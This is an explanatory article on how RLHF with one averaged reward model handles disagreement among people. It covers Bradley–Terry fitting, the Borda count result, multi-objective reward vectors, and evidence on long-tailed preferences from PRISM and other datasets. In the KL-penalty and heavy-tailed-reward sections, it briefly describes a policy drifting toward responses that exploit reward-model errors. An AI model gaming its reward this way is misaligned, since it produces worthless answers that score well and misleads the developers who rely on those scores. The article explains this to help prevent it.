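# Training AI on long-tailed human preferences: the problem with one averaged reward model, and reinforcement learning with several objectives

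## What is being averaged, and whose preferences form the long tail?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Developers ask many people to choose between pairs of answers, then use those choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The method became widely known with ChatGPT, and some form of it is still a standard stage in making a chat assistant. However, an answer's score is the same for everybody, so when people want different things, the language model learns to maximise a single score that has to stand for all of them.

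People disagree about how long an AI's answers should be. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a public dataset in which people living in 35 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies. In their written comments, 7% of the 1,396 participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24% for longer ones. The true shares are probably higher, because the text-matching rules used to count these requests caught only about a fifth of them. On average, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rivals scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF tends to make models more verbose because developers fit them to the average preference of many labellers, although not every user wants longer answers.

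### From choices to a trained model

RLHF starts with a model that can already answer questions. Developers usually get one by training on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They give this model a prompt, x, and sample two responses, y₁ and y₂. Lambert shows two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark bedroom, and the other is a plan with headings and lists. Suppose 100 people compare the two and 70 pick the plan.

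Each choice records which response a person preferred, but not why. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM in which someone asked who the South African president was and preferred a two-sentence reply naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the bare answer "Jacob Zuma". The preferred reply was both longer and correct, so nobody can tell from this one label which of the two mattered.

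The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that gives a single number, r(x, y). To connect that number to the choices, they assume the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person shown prompt x picks y₁ over y₂. The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability: a difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Fitting means choosing the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently minimising the average of

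$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. For the sleep question the best fit puts the plan ahead by log(70/30), about 0.85. Only the gap carries information. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every reward leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

A gap of 0.85 fits two quite different populations. In one, 70 people always want the plan and 30 never do. In the other, all 100 people waver in the same way and each picks the plan seven times in ten. The Bradley–Terry model describes the second population, and the fitted reward is identical for both. (With many rival responses in play, the fitted ranking follows the Borda count, the share of comparisons a response wins, averaged over people and rivals.)

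In the last step developers train the language model, now called the policy, against the fitted reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here π is the policy, which gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y | x). D is the pool of training prompts, 𝔼 is an average, and π₀ is the starting model. The first term is the policy's average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over responses of π(y | x) · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)). It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely give. The reward model is only an estimate, and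 without the penalty the policy can drift towards responses that exploit errors in the reward model.

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Say the starting model gives the one-sentence answer and the plan equally often. Switching entirely to the plan raises the average reward by 0.42 and produces a KL of 0.69. At β = 1 the cost exceeds the gain, so the policy stops part of the way. At β = 0.1 the cost is only 0.07, and an almost complete switch pays. (Notation varies between papers: Liu and colleagues write τ for this strength, and some authors use β for its inverse.)

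Three algorithms recur in this literature. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) makes a token more likely when the result is better than a separately learned value function predicted, and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and normalises each one's reward using the group's mean and standard deviation. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model, and aims at the same KL-penalised objective.

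### Several scores instead of one

The alternative to a single reward is a reward vector, a list of one response's scores, one for each objective. The table below gives invented scores out of ten for four answers to the sleep question on two objectives, brevity and completeness.

| Answer | Brevity | Completeness | Sum at weights 0.5 / 0.5 | Sum at weights 0.8 / 0.2 | Sum at weights 0.2 / 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
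| One line | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 7.6 | 3.4 |
| Tight paragraph | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Full page | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Rambling paragraph | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The tight paragraph beats the rambling one on both qualities, so nobody who cares only about these two has a reason to choose the rambling one. Between any two of the other three answers, each is better on one quality and worse on the other. Those three make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. The same idea applies to whole policies, using each policy's average scores instead of a single answer's scores.

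Choosing a point on the front requires a judgement about how much each objective counts. A weight vector expresses that judgement (many papers confusingly call it a preference vector), and the weighted sum turns the list back into one number. Any such conversion is called a scalarisation. In the table, equal weights select the tight paragraph, and the lopsided weights select the one-liner or the full page. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader term utility function for the conversion rule. If developers know the rule in advance and it will not change, they can train one policy for it. Otherwise, they can train a set of policies and leave the choice until someone uses the system. A weighted sum is the simplest rule, but it may fail to capture the trade-off that people intend.

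Papers in this field switch between two meanings of "objective": a quality of the response, as in the table, and the satisfaction of a person or group. When the objectives are qualities, the weights 0.8 and 0.2 describe a person's taste, which one can learn by asking or watching that person. If the two columns instead held Ana's and Ben's satisfaction, with the same figures, the arithmetic would not change, but the weights would make Ana count four times as much as Ben. More data about Ana and Ben cannot settle whether that is right.

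Vamplew and colleagues give each person a utility function over the qualities, then use a further function to merge people's utilities into a decision. Separating qualities from people also matters for computation, because most existing algorithms for vector rewards are efficient only for a small number of objectives. A designer can choose to score three or four qualities, but a list with one entry per person may be enormous.

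*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with film reviews in which a majority wanted positive sentiment and hardly cared about length, while a minority wanted concise text and was indifferent to sentiment. A reward vector of (sentiment, conciseness) is then nearly the same as one of (majority satisfaction, minority satisfaction), which makes it easy to confuse objectives that represent qualities with objectives that represent groups. The two vectors match only because each group cares about exactly one quality, whereas ordinary users care about several at once, in differing proportions.

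### The long tail

One can describe a person's preferences as a private reward function, which gives the score that person would assign to every response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats a population as a distribution over such functions, without first sorting people into groups. A few of the functions may be common, and they form the head of the distribution. The long tail consists of many preferences, each held by few people. Whether someone is in the tail depends on the preference in question. For example, a person may want answers of the usual length but belong to a small minority that dislikes bulleted lists.

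Chakraborty and colleagues work with groups, which makes the averaging explicit:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sum_{g} \eta_g \, p_g(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

Here p_g is the probability that a member of group g prefers y₁, and η_g is that group's share of the comparisons. In RLHF, developers fit a single reward model to the left side, which is the average of these probabilities weighted by η_g. The weights match the groups' shares of users only if every group labels in proportion to its size.

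Disagreement in the data can come from labellers' mistakes as well as from unusual preferences. Standard reward modelling treats all conflicting choices as noisy readings of one common truth, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Choice sharpness, written κ, distinguishes mistakes from unusual preferences. If a person values two responses at u₁ and u₂, the probability of picking the first is σ(κ(u₁ − u₂)). A careless labeller has a κ near zero and picks almost at random whatever the values are, while a person with an unusual preference may have a high κ but values that differ from most people's.

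Repeated conversations help to tell real differences in preference from slips, because slips do not persist from one conversation to the next. In PRISM, the differences over length did persist. Chen and colleagues found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight when they rated later ones. But participants had a median of six conversations each, which was too few to estimate any one person's weight well.

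Other authors use "long tail" for rare prompts. *Circuit-Aware Reward Training* (Liu, 2025) splits the inputs to a reward model into a common part and a rare part, and argues that reward models go wrong on the rare part because they have seen little of it. This shortage of examples can occur even where everybody agrees. For example, people who ask about an obscure tax treaty may all want the same correct answer. The disagreement over length, however, can arise on even the most ordinary prompt. Collecting more unusual prompts helps with the shortage of examples but does little to address disagreement.

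"Heavy-tailed rewards" are a statistical property of the scores, separate from the long tail of human preferences. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies scores by how quickly extreme values become improbable. The probability that a score exceeds t in absolute value falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor, where K sets the scale. Scores count as heavy-tailed when θ is below 1. Such scores can make the KL penalty ineffective. For example, the starting model might give a worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model might wrongly score that response at 10,000. A policy that gives it once in a thousand times would gain about 10 points of average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting model of roughly 0.006. This could happen even with a reward model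 fitted to the choices of one perfectly consistent person.

A long tail of rare preferences can contain most users. In a hypothetical population with one group of 40% and thirty groups of 2% each, 60% of people are outside the largest group, and two users picked at random belong to different groups 83% of the time. If everyone supplies feedback at the same rate, a set of 10,000 comparisons contains 4,000 from the large group and 200 from each small one.

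The average's effect on these people depends on how much the small groups agree with one another. Suppose everyone reliably picks the response they prefer, and the thirty groups split evenly over some question, such as whether the sleep plan beats the single sentence. The large group then makes the result 70 to 30, which gives the same gap of 0.85 as before. At least 26 of the thirty groups would have to agree to outvote it. A preference particular to one small group has even less influence. If its members always pick the response they want and everybody else is indifferent, the split is 51 to 49 and the fitted gap is 0.04, however much the 2% care about it.

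## How much do people disagree about what an AI should say?

How often people disagree depends on which answers they compare. They have more reason to disagree about whether a religious or a secular reply is better for someone in mourning than about two correct replies to a question about the capital of France. Datasets differ in the kinds of answers they compare and in who took part, so their disagreement rates can't be combined into a single figure.

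### Ratings, votes and open answers

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which is also the source of the earlier figures on answer length. They asked each person to have six conversations with AI models: two about anything, two about something that reflected the person's values, and two about something controversial where the person lived. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

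PRISM participants wrote their own messages, so the study does not measure how often people disagree about the same pair of responses. Kirk and colleagues instead measured disagreement about which models people preferred. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of coming top when it appeared with three others picked at random. That is well above the 25% expected if all four were equally popular, but another model still came top more often than not. Some of this disagreement could arise because people asked about different things. But differences between people persisted across near-identical prompts, such as a cluster of "Does God exist?" questions from seven religious and seven irreligious participants.

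Other datasets collect several votes on the same pair. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, used three of them. In MultiPref, ordinary and expert workers say which of two answers is better, and whether clearly or slightly. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, labellers give a score whose sign shows which answer they prefer. After cleaning, the three sets held roughly 8,000, 9,000 and 20,000 comparisons, and Fang and colleagues write that a substantial fraction of comparisons in such datasets receive split votes. (They also used a fourth set, PersonalLLM, but its ten "voters" are reward models, so its splits are not evidence about people.)

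These vote shares don't reliably show how the public divides. Fang and colleagues discard every pair whose votes tie exactly, which are the most contested pairs. Small panels also hide disagreement. If the public divides 70 to 30 over a pair, three randomly chosen voters will all agree 37% of the time. If only 2% of the public holds a preference, 94% of such three-person panels will include nobody who holds it.

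Another problem is that people can only disagree over the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person picked a favourite from four answers to each of 20 everyday prompts. The researchers wrote or edited three of the four answers so that one was balanced and the other two were at opposite ends of a value scale. For most prompts, the scale ran either from traditional to secular values or from an emphasis on security to an emphasis on self-expression. Both scales come from research on the World Values Survey.

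In every country, most people's average choices lay near the middle of both scales, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four corners. When 21 language models answered the same prompts, nearly all their English answers landed in the secular, self-expressive corner, and the region they covered contained only 41% of the human scores. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four sampled answers contained no traditional answer, or none that emphasised security, so a labeller who wanted one could not vote for it.

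Asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one security-minded answer from 30% to 53%. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. More than 2,500 of its answer sets have judgments from at least ten people each, which is enough to see a 70-to-30 split but not a preference held by one person in fifty.

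Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed open-ended answers from the 1,500 PRISM participants, who were asked to describe in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of people. Warmth and friendliness followed at 23%, then usefulness and politeness at 22% each.

Different requests do not always conflict, since the same answer may please one person who asks for politeness and another who asks for accuracy. People disagreed more clearly about human-likeness. Of the 15% who mentioned it, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 11% who mentioned guardrails, 65% were in favour and 23% against. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some meant claims with reputable sources, some meant hearing every side, and some meant unpopular views that they thought an AI would otherwise suppress.

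### Is there a long tail?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the open answers into 51 kinds of value, 41 of which had at least one request. Nineteen of those had between one and twelve requests each, so fewer than 1% of participants asked for any given one. By this count, the long tail of nineteen values accounts for only 92 of about 4,160 requests, or 2%.

The count depends on the categories. The researchers took most of them from an existing framework, which has no categories for specific preferences about brevity or style. A request for Gen Z slang and a request for answers that fit the writer's religion both went under "customisation", which 12% of people asked for. Finer categories would have moved many requests from the head of the distribution into the tail. The sorting is also not very reliable. When a second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, agreement was moderate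 (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A second approach lets an algorithm form the groups. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this for 720 PRISM users in *P-GenRM*. They had a language model describe each user's preferences from past choices, turned the descriptions into lists of numbers, and sorted these into 50 clusters with K-means, which assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. They then adjusted the centres to predict choices better and reassigned the descriptions.

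| Cluster | Preference samples |
|---|---|
| Smallest | 18 |
| 25th percentile | 63 |
| Median | 105 |
| Mean | 154.8 |
| 75th percentile | 176 |
| Largest | 930 |

Zhang, Lin and colleagues call this a clear long-tail distribution. The largest cluster holds about 12% of the samples and the smallest about 0.2%. These are shares of samples, not of people. Someone who talked more contributes more samples, and one person's samples can fall into several clusters because the descriptions vary with the topic.

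The researchers also chose the number 50. K-means produces however many clusters the user specifies, even when the data form a single smooth cloud. With 10 clusters instead of 50, the average cluster would have been five times larger. Zhang, Lin and colleagues settled on 50 because more clusters added little information and raised costs. Prediction accuracy only weakly favors that number. On PRISM, it was 66.3% with 25 clusters, 67.5% with 50 and 67.2% with 125, and each figure has a standard error of nearly a point.

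Groups found among a small number of people may not be real. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, divided 21 people who had judged summaries of Reddit posts into two groups and fitted a reward model to each. The two models predicted choices with 53.2% and 52.7% accuracy, compared with 52.1% for one shared model and 50% for guessing. When the researchers described each person with eight numbers, some pairs of people looked very alike, with correlations up to 0.80. But 21 random lists of eight numbers would, on average, contain about two pairs with a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative. When the researchers used sixteen numbers per person, the highest correlation they reported was 0.45.

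The five-country survey found one broad hump on its value scales, with no separate clusters, so the tail may not be a set of small groups. The result is compatible with most people being unusual in some respect. If 80% of people are near the middle on each of ten questions, and their answers are independent, only about 11% are near the middle on all ten.

Recruitment also affects the shape. The 720 users were selected with a filter that an earlier team designed to find people whose choices are highly personal, which probably exaggerates the variety. PRISM as a whole over-represents the UK and the US, where Kirk and colleagues recruited census-matched samples, and its participants are disproportionately white, Western and educated. A cluster's size therefore reflects the recruitment quotas as much as how common its preferences are in the world. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting different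 samples of 100 people pick one model for everybody in the US. Compared with representative samples, all-white samples tended to pick models that suited the whole population slightly better but suited non-white people worse.

### Taste or noise?

A 70-to-30 split can arise because people have different fixed tastes or because everyone wavers in the same way. The most direct way to tell which is to ask the same people again, after long enough that they don't just remember their first answer. If tastes are fixed, nobody changes their answer. If everyone wavers alike, each person has a 42% chance of reversing (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). PRISM doesn't include this test, because participants were asked to hold six separate conversations, not to judge the same answers twice. Researchers have had to rely on less direct evidence, such as the persistence of people's taste for shorter answers across conversations.

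If people with the same background lean the same way, that is indirect evidence that their disagreement with others isn't just carelessness, because careless mistakes should be about as common in one group as in another. In PRISM's open answers, men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than others to ask for warmth and friendliness, and people with graduate degrees were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call these results exploratory because they tested many combinations without a prior hypothesis.

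Prediction is a stricter test. If people's tastes last, their earlier choices should help predict their later ones. The table gives the share of PRISM comparisons in which each method picked the answer the person preferred. The results come from the P-GenRM experiments, using Llama 3.1 models of two sizes.

| Method | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge, told nothing about the person | 52.0% | 54.0% |
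| Same judge, told the person's demographics | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| Same judge, shown some of the person's past choices | 56.2% | 57.1% |
| One reward model trained on everybody's choices | 63.3% | 63.4% |
| P-GenRM, which infers each person's criteria | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Demographics added a point at most, while past choices added three or four. This suggests that people do have lasting tastes, and that age, gender or country is a poor guide to them. The personalised model's lead over the shared one is only two to three points, and some of that may have nothing to do with knowing the person, because P-GenRM also writes out its reasoning before it gives a score. Three older personalised methods did worse than the shared model. (How such methods learn from so few choices is a matter for a later section.)

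I find one further result from these experiments more telling than the two-point lead.

When Zhang, Lin and colleagues scored answers using the preferences of eight similar users but not the person's own, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 65.3% to 57.7%. People in the same cluster evidently still want different things.

All of these figures are lower bounds on how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste. About a third of choices remain unpredicted. Some of these are slips, and others reflect tastes too particular to infer from the three past choices P-GenRM is given.

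Split votes are hard to interpret because they may reflect mistakes or real differences in taste. If most were mistakes, training a reward model on the majority's choice should work better than training it on the vote shares. Fang and colleagues compared the two methods on 8-billion-parameter models using the Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, so lower is better. On one benchmark, models trained on MultiPref scored 0.203 with vote shares and 0.244 with majority labels. For models trained on HelpSteer2, vote shares did better on one benchmark (0.130 against 0.141) and worse on the other (0.248 against 0.235). Even a consistent advantage for vote shares would not prove that tastes differ, since a close vote can also mean that two answers are about equally good.

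### Do larger reward models cope better?

*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is an older, often-cited study of how reward models handle disagreement. It asked three annotators to look at 150 pairs of answers from six datasets and estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. It then compared the estimates with the predictions of a small reward model that was popular at the time. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with one correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. It was about the same for pairs whose answers paraphrased each other (0.63) as for other pairs (0.64), although the researchers had expected a lower correlation for paraphrases.

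This is weak evidence, because the annotators were guessing at other people's votes and part of the gap came from data the model hadn't trained on. On the four datasets it had trained on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69.

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, trained reward models on a mixture of five preference datasets, covering helpfulness, harmlessness, open conversation, web-based question answering and summarisation. At 1.4 billion parameters, the mixed model was less accurate on every dataset than a model trained on that dataset alone. At 7 billion, it was more accurate on three of the five, and the gap on the other two was smaller. However, its predicted probabilities still matched its actual success rate less closely than those of the separate models did.

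The five datasets differ mainly in their tasks, so they don't show that scale solves the problem. A large enough model can recognise a request for a summary and apply the standards for summaries, but it can't tell from an ordinary prompt which of two people with opposite tastes wrote it. The P-GenRM experiments fit this explanation. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the shared reward model's accuracy from 67.2% to 71.1% on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but only from 63.3% to 63.4% on PRISM. However, the two models differ in more than size, because the researchers trained the larger one with a method that saves compute by updating few parameters.

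### What the data cannot show

Researchers cannot estimate the preferences of people who never took part. PRISM includes only people who can write English, and Community Alignment covers five countries. Even among the people researchers do sample, rare preferences are easy to miss. If one person in a thousand holds a preference, a sample of 720 has about an even chance of including no one who holds it, and if it includes just one, that person would not form a cluster.

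The data also give little information about how much people care. A vote records only which answer someone preferred. PRISM's slider also records how highly they rated each answer, but one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are hard to compare between people.

People's choices can differ from what they say they want. PRISM participants rated the importance of various qualities in the survey, but these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for their choices after a conversation. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations for factual errors and found two in which the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes, although truthfulness was the most common request. Those users may not have noticed the errors, in which case their choices don't reflect their preferences.

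PRISM is also limited evidence about how long people want answers to be. Kirk and colleagues instructed every model to reply in 50 words or fewer, so that length would not dominate the ratings. Participants who asked for longer or shorter answers were reacting to differences within that range, so their ratings cannot show how many would want a full page.

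## What does a single reward model learn when people disagree?

The input to a reward model is a prompt and a response. It does not include who judged the response, what that person needed or which instructions they were following, although all of these can affect the choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's choices but is missing from this input. Hidden context includes both momentary slips and lasting tastes, so their analysis applies no matter how much of the disagreement in datasets such as PRISM is noise.

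### The Borda count theorem

Write u(y, z) for the value of response y in hidden context z. If z is just the identity of the labeller, u(y, z) is that person's private reward function. The average utility of a response, ū(y), is the mean of u(y, z) over all contexts. Its Borda count is

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

where P(y ≻ y′) is the share of votes that y gets against a rival y′.

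Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting gives one response a higher reward than another exactly when the first has a higher Borda count. They assume unlimited data, comparisons between pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give every response any score. Halpern and colleagues drop the requirement of uniform sampling, as long as both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. The Borda count then gives more weight to rivals that appear more often.

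The proof takes a few lines. At the best fit, no small change to any one reward can reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to r(y) is proportional to the win rate that the rewards predict for y, averaged over rivals, minus the win rate that y really has. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)\big]$$

If we replace r(y) on the right with a variable t, we get a function that always rises with t and is the same for every response (counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie). One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

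*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves a matching theorem for DPO, which skips the reward model. With enough data, the responses whose probability rises most relative to the starting model are those with the highest Borda counts.

### A majority with little at stake

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they prefer answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, or answers that cover something else instead. Most users, say 80%, come from high-income families.

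The example doesn't give utilities, so suppose that dropping the grant information is worth +1 to each high-income user, who gets a slightly more relevant answer, and −10 to each low-income user, who may never learn how to pay for college. Dropping it then changes average utility by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, a net loss. But if everyone reliably picks the answer they prefer, 80% vote to drop it, and the fitted reward is higher for the answer without the grant information by log(80/20), or 1.39. The votes and the reward would be the same if each low-income user lost 10,000 instead of 10.

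Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, people choose more consistently when more is at stake, so their votes partly reflect the intensity of their preferences. With a choice sharpness κ of 1, high-income users vote to drop the information only σ(1) = 73% of the time, and low-income users almost never do, but 58.5% of all votes still favour dropping it.

| Choice sharpness κ | High-income users voting to drop | Low-income users voting to drop | All users |
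|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 26.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.7% | 49.9% |
| 1 | 73.1% | under 0.01% | 58.5% |
| 2 | 88.1% | under 0.01% | 70.5% |
| Perfectly reliable | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The minority wins only when people choose very noisily, with κ at about 0.5 or less. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so when κ is small, vote shares are roughly proportional to utilities, and averaging votes is much like averaging utilities. The curve flattens further from zero, so at κ = 1, a low-income user who loses 10 units of utility votes almost exactly like one who loses 5. Careful labellers make the result worse for the minority in this example because their votes carry no information about how much they care.

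### Averaging votes and averaging utilities

Much of the argument over single reward models depends on the difference between averaging votes and averaging utilities, which another result in *Distributional Preference Learning* makes precise. If people choose reliably, the Borda count of a response y is its average percentile across people. Each person's percentile for y is the share of responses they value less than y, counting ties as half. Average utility is the average of the values themselves. Someone who would suffer badly from an answer can rank it last, but the Borda count does not reflect how much worse it is for them than the other answers.

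As a result, Borda count tends to give less weight than average utility does to extreme likes and dislikes. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this may be good or bad. It hurts the low-income students, but a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. (Whether average utility is the right goal at all is a separate question, for a later section.)

A better fitting procedure would not recover average utility from the same votes. Suppose everyone values response a at 0. In one population, half the people value response b at 3 and half at −1, so b is better than a by 1 on average. In another, half value b at 1 and half at −3, so b is worse than a by 1 on average. Both populations split their votes 50–50. Any procedure that uses only the votes must therefore return the same ranking for both populations, and that ranking will be wrong for at least one of them.

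Shirali and colleagues extend this impossibility to any continuous model of noisy choice. One of their proofs concentrates the stakes in fewer and fewer people, as in a long tail. If everyone prefers y to its rival by 1, y gets 73% of the votes at κ = 1. If instead one person in a thousand prefers y by 1,000 and everyone else is indifferent, the average preference for y is still 1. But y then gets only 50.05% of the votes, which looks like a tie with any realistic amount of data.

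These proofs assume anonymous votes, so nobody can tell which votes came from the same person. Several comparisons from each person can reveal more, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many are enough. Public voting sites collect few comparisons per person. An early dataset from LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average.

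Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree if people's departures from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, given a mild technical requirement. Random errors may meet these conditions, but lasting tastes usually don't, because someone who likes brevity departs from the average in the same direction on every short answer. The rankings may still agree in that case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

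It is tempting to put all this down to majorities outvoting minorities, but Borda count can also overrule a majority. *Distributional Preference Learning* contains an example with three responses:

| Response | Values | Average utility | Votes against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for 40% | 6.0 | 60% against b, 60% against c | 60% |
| b | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 40% against a, 90% against c | 65% |
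| c | 2 for everyone | 2.0 | 40% against a, 10% against b | 25% |

Response a has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the other responses. (The 10% who value b at only 1 are among the 40% who get nothing from a.) The reward model still ranks b first because so many people prefer b to c.

Developers can unknowingly change the voting rule, and with it this outcome. Many collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice as the label. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat by a majority. Response a then comes first, as it should if the goal is the highest average utility. But the low-income students still don't get the grant information, because 80% of users vote against it.

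### A summary that nobody much wants

Response b in the table came first because hardly anyone disliked it. Shirali and colleagues give an example of the same effect in which three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths.

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
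| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

At κ = 1, the reward model ranks the medium summary first because it narrowly beats both the short and the long one, even though it has the lowest average utility and no type strongly favours it. The type that wants long summaries and the type that slightly prefers medium each pick medium over short 73% of the time, while the type that wants short summaries does so only 5% of the time. Averaged over the three types, medium beats short 50.3% of the time. It beats long by the same margin, because the types that want long and short summaries swap percentages in that comparison.

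The lead is only 0.3 points because, with κ = 1, people with a slight preference sometimes pick the summary they like less. If everyone reliably picked the summary they preferred, the medium summary would beat each rival by two votes to one.

Halpern and colleagues describe the general tendency as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. They also report the standard criticism that this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. In the summary example, the reward model would have ranked the summaries in the same order if the two extreme types had cared ten times as much about getting their way. It therefore did not choose medium because it was a fair compromise, although a reader may reasonably think it was one.

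### Why the choice of rivals matters

The Bradley–Terry model can describe each type of user correctly and still fail to describe them together. Under the model, the log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference in their rewards. These differences add, so the odds of y₁ over y₂ must equal the odds of y₁ over y₃ times the odds of y₃ over y₂. Averaging the vote shares of two types of user usually breaks this rule, because the logistic curve is not a straight line.

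Shirali and colleagues have an example with two equally common types, which shows how this goes wrong:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

If both types choose with κ = 1, y₁ gets 57.5% of the votes against y₃, and y₃ gets 48.0% against y₂. If a single Bradley–Terry model described the whole population, y₁ would therefore get 55.5% against y₂. It actually gets 49.8%, so y₂ narrowly wins, and no set of three rewards can reproduce all three vote shares. The best fit is a compromise that gives more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data.

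The ranking therefore depends on which responses the developers happened to sample. If y₁ and y₂ appear equally often, the fitted reward ranks y₂ first when y₃ makes up 2% of the sampled responses and y₁ first when it makes up 4%, even though nobody's preferences have changed and y₃ is neither type's favourite. The margins are tiny at those settings but larger when all three are sampled equally often, where y₁ wins 53.6% of its comparisons and y₂ wins 51.1%. Unlimited data would not remove the effect, because these results already use exact vote shares.

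The ranking also depends on how carefully people choose. With equal sampling, halving κ from 1 to 0.5 ranks y₂ first again. y₂ has the highest average utility in every case.

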